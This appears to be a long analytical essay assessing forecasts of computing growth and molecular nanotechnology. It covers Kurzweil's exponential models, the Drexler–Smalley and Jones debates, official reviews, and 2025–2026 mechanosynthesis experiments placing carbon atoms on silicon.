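*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, puts the argument into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, with a and b as constants. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

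- V = aW. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = bV. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.

Together they give dW/dt = abW, and the solution is W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge and computing power both double every ln 2/(ab) years.

The exponential comes almost entirely from the second assumption. Discoveries might instead get harder, so that each time knowledge doubles, the same amount of computing yields half as much new knowledge. The growth in computing and the falling yield would then cancel, and knowledge would grow in a straight line. Kurzweil thought his assumption was conservative, since separate improvements to a computer multiply each other's effects. That is reasonable for computer design in the twentieth century, but the algebra can't show that it holds for every technology or for all time.

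Kurzweil then added the growing pool of money. If spending also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself grows, a pattern he calls double exponential. He fitted such a curve to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023 the formula gives about 10¹⁶, which matches his estimate for a human brain and is a hundred times Moravec's. For 2049 it gives about 10²⁶, enough for 10 billion brains.

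The extra acceleration did not happen, and the data fit a plain exponential much better than a double one. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 bought about a hundredth as much computing in 2023 as Kurzweil had forecast, going by his own data. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months, but his 2005 formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023.

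A hundredth of 10¹⁶ is 10¹⁴, which is Moravec's figure for the brain if one calculation counts as one instruction. The cheap hardware he predicted therefore arrived about when he said it would, but nobody in 2023 could use a $1,000 computer to give a robot the all-round competence of a person.

### From 3 micrometres to 96 nanometres

Kurzweil predicted when nanotechnology would arrive by extrapolating the trend in the size of technology. He told Congress that electronic and mechanical technology were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, and that at this rate most technology would be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s.

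At this rate, parts shrink by a factor of 5.6 × 5.6, or about 31, over two decades. A part 3 micrometres (3,000 nanometres) long in 2003 would be about 96 nanometres long in 2023, just under the 100-nanometre limit in the official definition of nanotechnology.

The result is sensitive to the rate of shrinkage. Two years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put that rate at a factor of "about four" per decade. At that rate, the same part would shrink 16-fold in two decades, to 188 nanometres, and would take another four or five years to pass the limit. He also wrote that chip features halved in size every 5.4 years, which is a factor of 3.6 per decade.

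The bigger problem is that a part can be small without being atomically exact. A cube of silicon 96 nanometres on a side contains about 44 million atoms. Chip makers shape silicon by shining patterned light on a wafer and chemically adding or removing material, without choosing where each atom goes.

Shrinking a part can even make its composition less predictable. Chips work because engineers add small numbers of impurity atoms to the silicon. Moravec recounts that by the mid-1970s each component held so few of these atoms that engineers expected random variation to ruin most components. Better ways of implanting impurities solved the problem, but engineers were still scattering atoms and relying on averages. A size curve can show when parts will shrink below 100 nanometres, but not when an assembler will arrive, because an assembler would build in a completely different way.

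### Curves that level off

Exponential growth in the real world usually stops. Bacteria in a dish run out of food, and every method of making computers runs into some physical limit.

Kurzweil agreed that each method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. But he argued that the plateau creates pressure for a new method, which starts another S-curve, and that a chain of these curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing, probably with carbon nanotubes, to take over.

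Moravec similarly replied that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," and pointed to the failure of earlier warnings. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips approached 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote articles explaining why progress would soon stop. They listed overheating, interference between wires and several other problems, all of them real. Chip makers solved them with ideas that had been in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up.

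Since then the record has been mixed. From about 2005, chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds much without overheating, so they put more processors on each chip. Shrinkage slowed too. At Kurzweil's 2003 rate, features of about 100 nanometres should have shrunk to about 3 nanometres by the mid-2020s. The gates that switch the transistors are still more than ten nanometres long, although chip makers use names like "3 nanometre" as marketing labels for their processes. Carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon in the 2010s. Computing kept getting cheaper anyway, mostly because engineers found better ways to use silicon.

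So the price trend outlasted the easy shrinking, as Kurzweil expected, even though he picked the wrong successor. It is harder to know whether the trend will continue, because four earlier changes of method are a small sample and nothing guarantees that a better technology will be ready each time an old one reaches its limits. The replies also depend on money. Chip makers could pay for each improvement by selling the chips it produced, but nobody has yet sold an assembler, so its developers have no such income.

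### Which machines go on the chart?

A trend line depends on which machines are plotted. Kurzweil used 49 famous computers. Famous computers are often the best of their time, so his line tracks the best machines available rather than what a typical buyer got. His 2024 chart also shows the best price-performance achieved.

The choice of measure matters just as much, because a forecaster could defend very different dates with different measures of the same industry. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil gives halving times of 1.1 years for the cost of a transistor cycle and 5.4 years for the size of chip features. He gives doubling times of 1.8 years for processor speed and two years for the number of transistors in Intel's processors. He also compares the computer he used as a student in 1967 with his 2004 machine, gets a doubling time of 18.5 months, and argues that better memory and software would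 shorten it.

The dispute continues. According to the LessWrong post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, several sober analyses find that the computing power a dollar buys doubles only every two to three years. The post defends Kurzweil by adding one recent graphics card to his chart and finding that the old trend continues. One well-chosen product can't settle the matter, and a graphics card also needs a computer around it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, includes the cost of the server when it prices data-centre chips.

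Selection can't explain the whole trend, though. Moravec's chart used a different but overlapping set of machines, and AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gathers further datasets, including one by the economist William Nordhaus. They show the same long fall in costs, although AI Impacts suspects that Nordhaus mislabelled an axis by about seven orders of magnitude. Costs have clearly fallen, but the exact doubling time, which largely determines the date, is uncertain.

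### Computers and everything else

In 2003 and 2005, Kurzweil claimed that the law applied to all of technology and could be measured most precisely in information technologies. His 2024 book states it for "information technologies like computing". The evidence for this narrower claim is much better.

Transport is the usual counterexample. One objection in the LessWrong discussion *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* is that four decades without meaningful progress in transport are hard to reconcile with any such law. Others in the discussion replied that engineers could probably build a faster airliner but it would have no market, and that cars had become much safer. Both replies are fair, but anyone who makes them concedes that speed did not grow exponentially. A sceptic could add that the law is hard to test if its defenders may change the measure whenever one stops improving.

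In IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann disputes the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating. People often support it with a chart of productivity that stays almost flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. Nordmann attributes the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and denies that this is the same as technological progress. Kurzweil's statement that the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress at today's rate has a related weakness, because nobody has defined a unit of progress.

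DNA sequencing is Kurzweil's best example outside electronics. The cost of reading one letter of DNA fell from about $10 in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004, and the chemistry has little to do with transistors. But the product is still information, so a sequencing company can use a much smaller sample and sell the same data. Car makers can't shrink their product in the same way.

Kurzweil answered that physical products would become information too, "once nanotechnology-based manufacturing becomes a reality". A nanofactory would turn a design file into an object, so objects would get cheaper as computing did. That could well be true once nanofactories exist, but it doesn't help predict when the first one will arrive, because until then physical products don't follow the computing trend.

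### What recent measurements show

Computing for AI is growing faster than Kurzweil's yearly doubling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The computing used to train the leading language models grows about fivefold a year.

These are totals, so they reflect larger budgets as well as better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top laboratories have expanded faster than the world's supply and may hold a much larger share of it within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply does. The levelling-off objection then applies again, with money instead of physics as the limit, because spending on AI equipment and buildings is already close to $1 trillion a year and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up construction would require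 dramatic economic changes.

Software has improved quickly too, which partly answers the complaint that Kurzweil and Moravec counted only hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, which imply that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8, 6 or 7.5 months. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level chosen. That range is wide enough to support almost any forecast. The estimates also cover only the computing and cost required for things language models can already do, so they are little help in predicting how soon a robot will handle an unfamiliar kitchen.

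Neither Moravec's argument nor Kurzweil's includes a comparable curve for robot bodies. In 1994 Moravec wrote that the best robots cost as much as houses, and he expected mass production to bring the price down as it had for personal computers. Mass production usually makes machines cheaper, but the savings depend on how many are sold, so a chart of computer prices can't show when robots will become affordable. The gap is wider for molecular manufacturing. Kurzweil's chart of mechanical devices tracks their size, but to date an assembler from a trend, he would have needed a record of how many atoms machines could place correctly in an hour and how often they made mistakes.

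## Is molecular nanotechnology physically possible, and does that make it near?

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology had no record of atoms placed per hour to extrapolate, so they relied on an argument from physics. They said the machines would break no known law, and many took this as a reason to expect them soon. The argument is fairly strong, in that nobody has refuted it and Richard Jones, one of the most persistent critics of molecular nanotechnology, agrees that it contradicts no physical law. But the argument is about finished machines, so it helps little in predicting when anyone will build the first one.

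### Drexler's argument

Drexler made his full case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook that grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seven chapters cover physical principles, and six cover components and systems, from bearings and gears to whole factories. Only two cover how engineers might develop this technology from existing tools.

The argument again starts with the ribosome, but Drexler thought engineers should be able to do better than biology. Cells are made of soft materials such as protein, and evolution can only modify what already exists, but an engineer could start afresh with diamond. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), Jones, then a physicist at the University of Sheffield, called the example of biology Drexler's most compelling argument, though he drew a different lesson from it.

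Stiff machines could also do chemistry without a liquid, because conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together in a vacuum. Drexler described the advantages in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He argued that controlling the molecules' positions would prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules that never meet can't react. He expected a device with well-chosen ingredients to complete about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

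That speed comes from small size, since a moving part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), which reports Open Philanthropy's investigation, Drexler claimed that such systems could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and double a factory's capital stock in the same time.

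A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single robotic arm placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to assemble it. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms working at once. The small size of the arms makes that number more plausible. The arm described in MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* has only a few million atoms, so that many would weigh less than a gram in total, not counting the frame, conveyors and power supply.

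In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) worked out the details of a factory that would join the arms' output into larger and larger blocks. He covered its power needs, its joints and damage from background radiation, and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself.

Errors are a serious problem at this scale. If an arm misplaced one atom in 10¹⁵, a one-kilogram product would still contain 50 billion mistakes. Drexler proposed the usual engineering solution, including spare parts so that the product works even when some components are faulty.

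### How much would a molecular arm shake?

Heat keeps all atoms in motion, so an arm 100 nanometres long would tremble. Drexler needed stiff parts because a tip that strayed as far as the next atom would often start a reaction in the wrong place.

The size of the error follows from treating the arm as a spring. A spring of stiffness k_s that is displaced by a distance x stores energy ½k_s x². At temperature T, heat gives this motion an average energy of ½k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the formula that Freitas uses in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999):

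typical position error = √(k_BT / k_s)

For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the calculation is:

1. k_BT is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin times 298 kelvin, or 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. Dividing by 10 newtons per metre gives 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres.
3. The square root is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres.

The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the typical error is about an eighth of a bond length. Suppose the nearest wrong site is 0.25 nanometres away, and the arm makes a mistake whenever it strays more than halfway there. That would take an error six times the typical size, which happens about once in a billion tries if the errors follow a bell curve.

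A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre is also realistic, because scanning probe microscopes, which move a fine tip over a surface and can shift single atoms, already achieve it. They are far larger than Drexler's arm, but the formula depends only on temperature and stiffness.

This estimate assumes that everything between the tool and the workpiece is stiff, as Freitas and Merkle stress in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If the joint between the tool and the arm has a stiffness of only 1 newton per metre, the error more than triples, to about 0.07 nanometres. At 0.1 newtons per metre, it exceeds 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than the bond. Thermal shaking is no obstacle in principle, but it rules out floppy designs and poorly attached tools.

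### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

Putting the tip in the right place doesn't guarantee the right reaction. Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, made this objection the basis of the best-known attack on Drexler. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he wrote that Drexler's robots would never arrive.

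Smalley pointed out that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, as well as the two it joins. To control a reaction, he argued, a robot would need a separate finger to hold each atom in the area. The fingers would not all fit, because they are made of atoms too and the area is only about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right spot. Hal Finney, a follower of the field, copied out the main passages for a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* (2001). He thought they offered little to anyone who already knew Smalley's views.

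Drexler replied in the exchange that Baum introduced. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes work without them, as do enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, and the atoms inside would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. This is a good answer to the fat fingers objection. In his next letter, Smalley treated the reply as an admission that fingers would not work, and claimed without much argument that larger building blocks would need even more fingers.

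An illustration printed with the letters also addresses the sticky fingers objection. A tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond and pushes it into a strained bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break half of the double bond and pulls away to break the rest. The atom stays behind because the workpiece now holds it more firmly than the tool does. This shows how release could work for one reaction, at least on paper, but it doesn't establish how many other reactions would allow it.

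Drexler had mentioned enzymes only as examples of chemistry without fingers, but Smalley then took them to be part of the design. He objected that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that used them could never make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, and described its conveyors and computers. Smalley complained that Drexler had gone back to his "mechanical world". Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water was also too strong, since the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment.

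Drexler and Smalley never settled the most important question: how many reactions a machine can reliably force by pushing molecules together. Smalley agreed that pushing would produce a reaction but thought it would usually be the wrong one, and he expected the reactions that worked to make "a very, very short list". Drexler said that a designer could change the conditions or choose a different product. Both positions are coherent, and only calculations and experiments on particular reactions can decide between them.

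Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots, although Drexler had just described a factory without free-roaming robots. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who became another leading critic, later said in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had raised some important criticisms but misunderstood key parts of the proposal.

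### Jones's case for soft machines

Jones's objection was that Drexler had chosen the wrong kind of machine. In Physics World, he explained that engineering designs which work at everyday sizes work less and less well as they shrink. He used the example of a tiny submarine in a blood vessel, a common illustration of nanotechnology:

- **Viscosity.** For something so small, the drag of the liquid matters far more than momentum, so the submarine can't coast.
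- **Brownian motion.** Molecules of the liquid constantly hit the submarine from all sides, which knocks it about and bends its parts.
- **Surface forces.** Small objects have a lot of surface for their weight, so the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

Living cells use these effects. Random motion carries their molecules around, and stickiness holds together those whose shapes match. Proteins work by changing shape, without gears or pistons. Jones inferred that to build complex nanoscale machines, engineers should use soft materials and copy biology's methods. The quickest way would be to take working parts, such as molecular motors, out of cells and build them into artificial structures.

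This undermines Drexler's argument from the ribosome. In a 2005 debate at Nottingham, published by Moriarty and others, Jones agreed that biology proves nanoscale machines can exist, but questioned whether that proves Drexler's version feasible. Evolution has had billions of years to test soft, wet machines but has never produced a factory of diamond gears, so the case for hard machines rests only on calculations.

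Drexler's nanofactory avoids some of these problems because it is dry inside, with no liquid to push its parts around. On his blog, Jones said he wouldn't rule out Drexler's machines at 3 kelvin in an extremely good vacuum, but he found machines that work in ordinary conditions more interesting because of their medical uses. A reader replied that Jones had skipped the most interesting case, a machine with a dry interior and a sealed surface in contact with water.

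The parts of a dry machine would still vibrate at room temperature. The calculation above suggests that a stiff arm could tolerate this vibration, but a gearbox has many parts that must fit closely and slide past each other without sticking or generating too much heat. Jones expected this to be difficult and asked for a simulation of something moderately complicated, such as a gearbox.

Jones published a longer list of technical questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. One was whether the tiny cogs in Drexler's designs would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours to bond with than atoms in the interior, so they often rearrange, and a very small part is nearly all surface. In another post, *Debating Radical Nanotechnology*, Jones wrote that the advocates had met the list with "complete indifference".

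After Jones repeated his criticisms in a 2008 magazine article, Freitas and Merkle (2008) responded in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" and accused him of misunderstanding others. Their reply is fair on whether the machines are possible, since Jones had not claimed to prove otherwise. But research challenges take time to solve, and Jones's main conclusion had been about prospects. He thought Drexler's approach the "least likely to deliver", partly because it lacked the chip industry's huge base of experience and paying customers.

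### What would an experiment have to show?

Moriarty works with scanning probe microscopes, so he asked how someone would carry out the first step. Freitas had proposed making a tool for building diamond by growing a diamond crystal on a small tool molecule lying on a surface. The crystal, shaped like an upside-down pyramid, would serve as the tool's handle. In December 2004, Moriarty sent Chris Phoenix of CRN an eight-page critique, which Jones introduced in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines. Moriarty's main objection was that the crystal would probably not grow into the required shape.

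Phoenix replied that the experimenter could instead, as Freitas had suggested, press a broken microscope tip onto the tool molecule and let the two bond. Moriarty pointed out that Freitas himself called the result inferior, because the experimenter would have little control over the molecule's position, angle or stiffness. The thermal calculation shows that a loose attachment can undo the benefit of a stiff arm.

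The correspondence grew to 56 pages, which Jones published with *Is mechanosynthesis feasible? The debate continues*. In the discussion below that post, Moriarty explained what he would count as a demonstration:

- Mechanical force has to drive the reaction. Experimenters had already removed single hydrogen atoms from surfaces with a microscope tip, but they had used an electric field or current.
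- The tip must end in a known molecule chosen for the job. An ordinary metal tip of uncertain composition doesn't qualify.
- The experimenter must be able to switch from a tool that removes hydrogen to one that adds carbon, return to exactly the same spot, and reload the tool afterwards.
- The sequence must work reliably. In Freitas and Merkle's simulations, a tool placed a pair of carbon atoms correctly only about 20% of the time.

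Moriarty suggested a seven-step sequence as a test and considered it far beyond what anyone could do in 2005. He called even a simplified version with two microscope tips "hopelessly optimistic" on a five-year timescale. He also warned that one success would not quickly lead to many more, because *Nanosystems* gives no strategy for getting from a first diamond-building tool in a vacuum to the later stages. In May 2026, a group reported building carbon chains with a microscope tip, according to the Slashdot post *Mechanosynthesis Just Got Demonstrated*.

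The fat fingers problem came up again in a better, more specific form in a dispute over one reaction in *Nanosystems*. The reaction uses two tools at once, which approach a single hydrogen atom at right angles and must get within a few tenths of a nanometre of each other. Moriarty replied that real tips are blunt. Sharpened diamond tips had a radius of about 30 nanometres, and even a 1-nanometre tip would be too wide. Finney objected that Drexler had been describing a mature technology, so the reaction shouldn't be judged by the tips available in 2005. By Finney's argument, the critic would have to show that nobody could ever make a suitable tip.

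Finney is right about whether the reaction is possible. When it will happen depends on the tips available now and how quickly they are improving. Moriarty and the advocates were often answering these two questions separately.

According to Moriarty, Drexler responded to the same criticism by saying that a designer could simply pick another reaction. Jones summed up this attitude as "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". That is reasonable engineering, but each failure takes time and leaves fewer reactions to try. If only a handful work, the result might be a machine that makes one kind of diamond part, far from the assembler Drexler described in 1986.

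Drexler's later claims were narrower. He told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a universal assembler that can make any possible object. This makes the proposal easier to defend, but anyone who forecasts enormous economic change from it also has to argue that the materials it could still make would be enough to cause that change.

Moriarty remained a strong critic and said that reading *Nanosystems* closely had made him more critical. But he offered to try one or two steps in his laboratory if someone found a plausible mechanism, and he agreed to continue the discussion with Freitas as a collaboration.

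### What did the official reviews conclude?

The most careful official assessment is *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of *A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's review of American nanotechnology research, which Congress had ordered. The expert committee first asked whether people can manufacture materials and devices by letting molecules arrange themselves, a much easier question than Drexler's. It answered yes, because industry already makes membranes and simple medical sensors this way.

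But self-assembly has no built-in way to correct errors, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts until almost no finished product works. The committee therefore also considered factories that would build complex products with molecular precision, and cited *Nanosystems*. The committee said such factories would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects.

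The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it with existing tools. The committee concluded that the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan".

The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such factories could perform, their error rates, their speed, their energy efficiency, or the best line of research. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

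The chapter's one long-range date is for a different technology, computer chips. If chip makers kept halving their smallest features every five years, those features would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. The committee added that the actual course would depend on many things no one could predict, and that silicon transistors would stop working before features became that small.

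Unlike Smalley, the committee took the idea seriously, but it declined to say whether the factories would work. Drexler, writing for the Oxford Martin School in 2013, was therefore too generous in describing its assessment as favourable.

Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, reporting no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible and no interest in developing them from mainstream scientists or industry. According to GiveWell, though, the report covered the subject in only two pages, citing the Drexler–Smalley letters, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one chemist. The report is therefore better evidence of what mainstream scientists thought than of what is physically possible.

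GiveWell's 2015 review, a self-described "shallow overview", relied mainly on interviews. It found no scientific consensus on feasibility and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Interviewees generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that anyone could use soft machines to build hard ones.

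Jones's doubt matters because Drexler also preferred to start with soft machines. He imagined a device made of biological molecules that would work in liquid like a 3D printer, moving its head in steps of about a nanometre. He acknowledged that it would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately. Engineers would have to use it to build something stiffer, and repeat the process until they reached the machines described in *Nanosystems*. By 2015, Drexler and Jones agreed on roughly where to begin but disagreed about whether that route led to a nanofactory.

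### From "possible" to "soon"

In his open letter to Smalley, Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that a scientist who says something is possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who says it is impossible is probably wrong. Drexler meant the second half as a rebuke, but the first half applies to advocates of nanotechnology. CRN, for instance, had defended its dates by arguing that the theory had no known flaw.

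Knowing that a technology is physically possible is little help in predicting when it will be built. Drexler compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The National Research Council committee compared it to the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel and to current studies of space elevators. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and nobody has built a space elevator.

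The atomic bomb came quickly because physicists confirmed the first step by experiment within months and a government at war then spent about $2 billion on several methods at once. Molecular manufacturing had neither the quick experimental confirmation nor the wartime spending.

When molecular nanotechnology arrives also depends on the path to it. Drexler planned a path by "backward chaining". He started with the finished factory, asked what simpler system could build it, and repeated the question until he reached tools that chemists already had. The stages run from blocks that assemble themselves in liquid, through simple machines that also work in liquid, to machines that build diamond-like parts in a dry interior. This is a sensible way to find a path, but it can't show how long each stage will take. Four stages would take 20 years at five years each or 60 years at 15 years each, and the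 physics in *Nanosystems* is equally consistent with both.

Even advocates have not agreed on how to develop molecular nanotechnology. In 2007 the Foresight Institute published a roadmap whose contributors included Freitas, Hall, Jones and many scientists from American national laboratories. In a 2023 report, 31 years after *Nanosystems*, the institute described a workshop at which researchers and funders were still shortlisting basic designs, including a molecular 3D printer, "molecular legos" and direct assembly with a scanning probe microscope.

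The field also lacked money. Drexler told Smalley that uncoordinated science projects would never produce a nanofactory, which would need a planned engineering effort. In 2015 the US government budgeted over $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but GiveWell found no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. Two of the nonprofits working on it, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had incomes of $814,135 and $2,194 in 2013. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

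Advocates and critics disagree about how much a lack of money has slowed progress. In 2013 Drexler wrote that the biggest obstacles were "institutional and informational", although he also said the path would not be short. If he is right, a well-funded programme could bring the technology much sooner, and he and Phoenix told GiveWell that such a programme might take less than a decade. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard, in which case money would help much less.

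The evidence doesn't settle this. Slow progress is only weak evidence that the goal is impossible, because almost no one has funded the work. But even with more funding, researchers would still have needed a method for making the right tip and attaching it to Freitas's tool, and nobody could say how long finding one would take.

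## How far has atom-by-atom construction come by 2026?

By 2026, a research team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, could use mechanical force to bond carbon atoms to chosen spots on a silicon crystal, two atoms at a time. Most attempts succeeded, and the largest pattern the team had published contained 18 carbon atoms. The team avoided the problem of making the right tip by fixing its tools to the surface and building on the tip instead. These experiments are the best evidence so far that the chemistry Drexler proposed can work, but they are very far from a nanofactory.

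### From moving atoms to making bonds

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap, which reveals the position of individual atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported using one to drag xenon atoms into place on nickel. The xenon atoms only rested on the metal, without forming strong chemical bonds. Other experimenters soon learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off silicon with electrons from the tip. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used mechanical contact alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back.

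These methods gave experimenters little control over the end of the tip, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Experimenters often prepare a tip by touching it to the surface, which leaves its last few atoms in a random arrangement, so a reaction that works with one tip may fail with the next.

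### The inverted microscope

Barrera and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies swapped the sharp tip and the flat surface. Their "tip" is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. They heat it to 1,200 °C, which cleans it and blunts the point into a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. Molecules standing on a second piece of silicon now serve as the sharp probes. When the pyramid passes over one of them, current flows through the molecule and produces an image of the terrace, which is also the build site.

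Each molecule is a tool with four parts:

- Three flexible legs end in oxygen atoms, which bond to the silicon and hold the molecule upright.
- A rigid cage of carbon atoms, with one germanium atom at the top, forms the body.
- Two carbon atoms stand on the germanium. They are the material the tool can deliver.
- An iodine atom caps the carbon and stops it from reacting too early.

Chemists can make these molecules in bulk, so every tool has the same structure. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but those give a fainter image, so the operator can avoid them. Moving to another molecule is like changing the tip of an ordinary microscope, except that the new tool can return to exactly the same atoms.

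The team first used the tool to remove hydrogen. They raised the voltage to remove the iodine cap, lined up the exposed carbon with one hydrogen atom on the terrace, and set the voltage to zero. Then they moved the two sides 200 picometres (0.2 nanometres) closer, pulled back, took an image, and tried again, going 50 picometres further each time. In the trial they describe in detail, the hydrogen moved to the tool at 350 picometres. By their calculations, an energy barrier blocks the reaction when the two sides are far apart and disappears as they get closer. The reaction can therefore happen at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), where the atoms have very little heat energy to get over a barrier. The removal worked in 27 of 28 trials.

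### Adding carbon, May 2026

Removing atoms is only half of construction. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported using the same tool to add carbon. Their cycle runs as follows:

1. A layer of hydrogen covers the terrace and keeps it from reacting. The operator removes two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, which exposes a pair of reactive silicon atoms.
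2. The operator picks a tool and removes its iodine cap, well away from the build site.
3. The operator centres the tool on the exposed pair and sets the voltage to zero.
4. The two sides approach and retract, 50 picometres deeper each time. When they get close enough, the tool's outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms.
5. As the two sides separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The two carbon atoms stay on the terrace, tip over, and bond to the second silicon atom as well.
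6. The operator moves to a fresh tool and uses it to inspect the result.

The account of the bonds in steps 4 and 5 comes from a computer simulation, since the microscope only records images before and after. The team identified each product by comparing its image with simulated images and ruling out alternatives. This evidence is indirect but fairly convincing, because the tool also produces a different kind of image once it has lost its carbon, and an accidental removal of hydrogen looks different from a carbon transfer.

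The team then lined up a new tool with a carbon pair already on the terrace and added two more atoms, making a chain of four carbons attached to the silicon at both ends. Nobody had reported that structure before. Adding to the existing pair was the most important step, because building atom by atom requires adding to what is already there.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
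| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The last step may have the lowest rate because the site is getting crowded. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool or the new chain sometimes forms an unwanted bond with the neighbouring chain. With only 32 trials, the drop could partly be chance, but crowding would be a serious problem for anyone building a solid, where every atom has close neighbours.

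The 18-atom pattern consists of nine carbon pairs arranged in an X. Carbon pairs showed no visible change for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The longest chain is still four atoms, so the team has shown that it can start building upwards from a surface but has not yet built anything tall.

### Removing silicon, June 2026

Much of the tool's reliability came from the hydrogen layer. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. It delivered carbon in only 107 of 197 trials, or about 54% (the number of trials is the same as in May by coincidence). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The transferred carbon could settle in any of three arrangements.

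The calculated bond strengths help explain this. When the tool retracts, it pulls on the carbon-germanium bond and the new carbon-silicon bond. Their strengths, 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, differ by less than 1%, which is too little to predict which bond will break. The team could aim for a specific structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. This is roughly as expected, since five steps in a row, each with a 54% chance of success, all succeed about 5% of the time.

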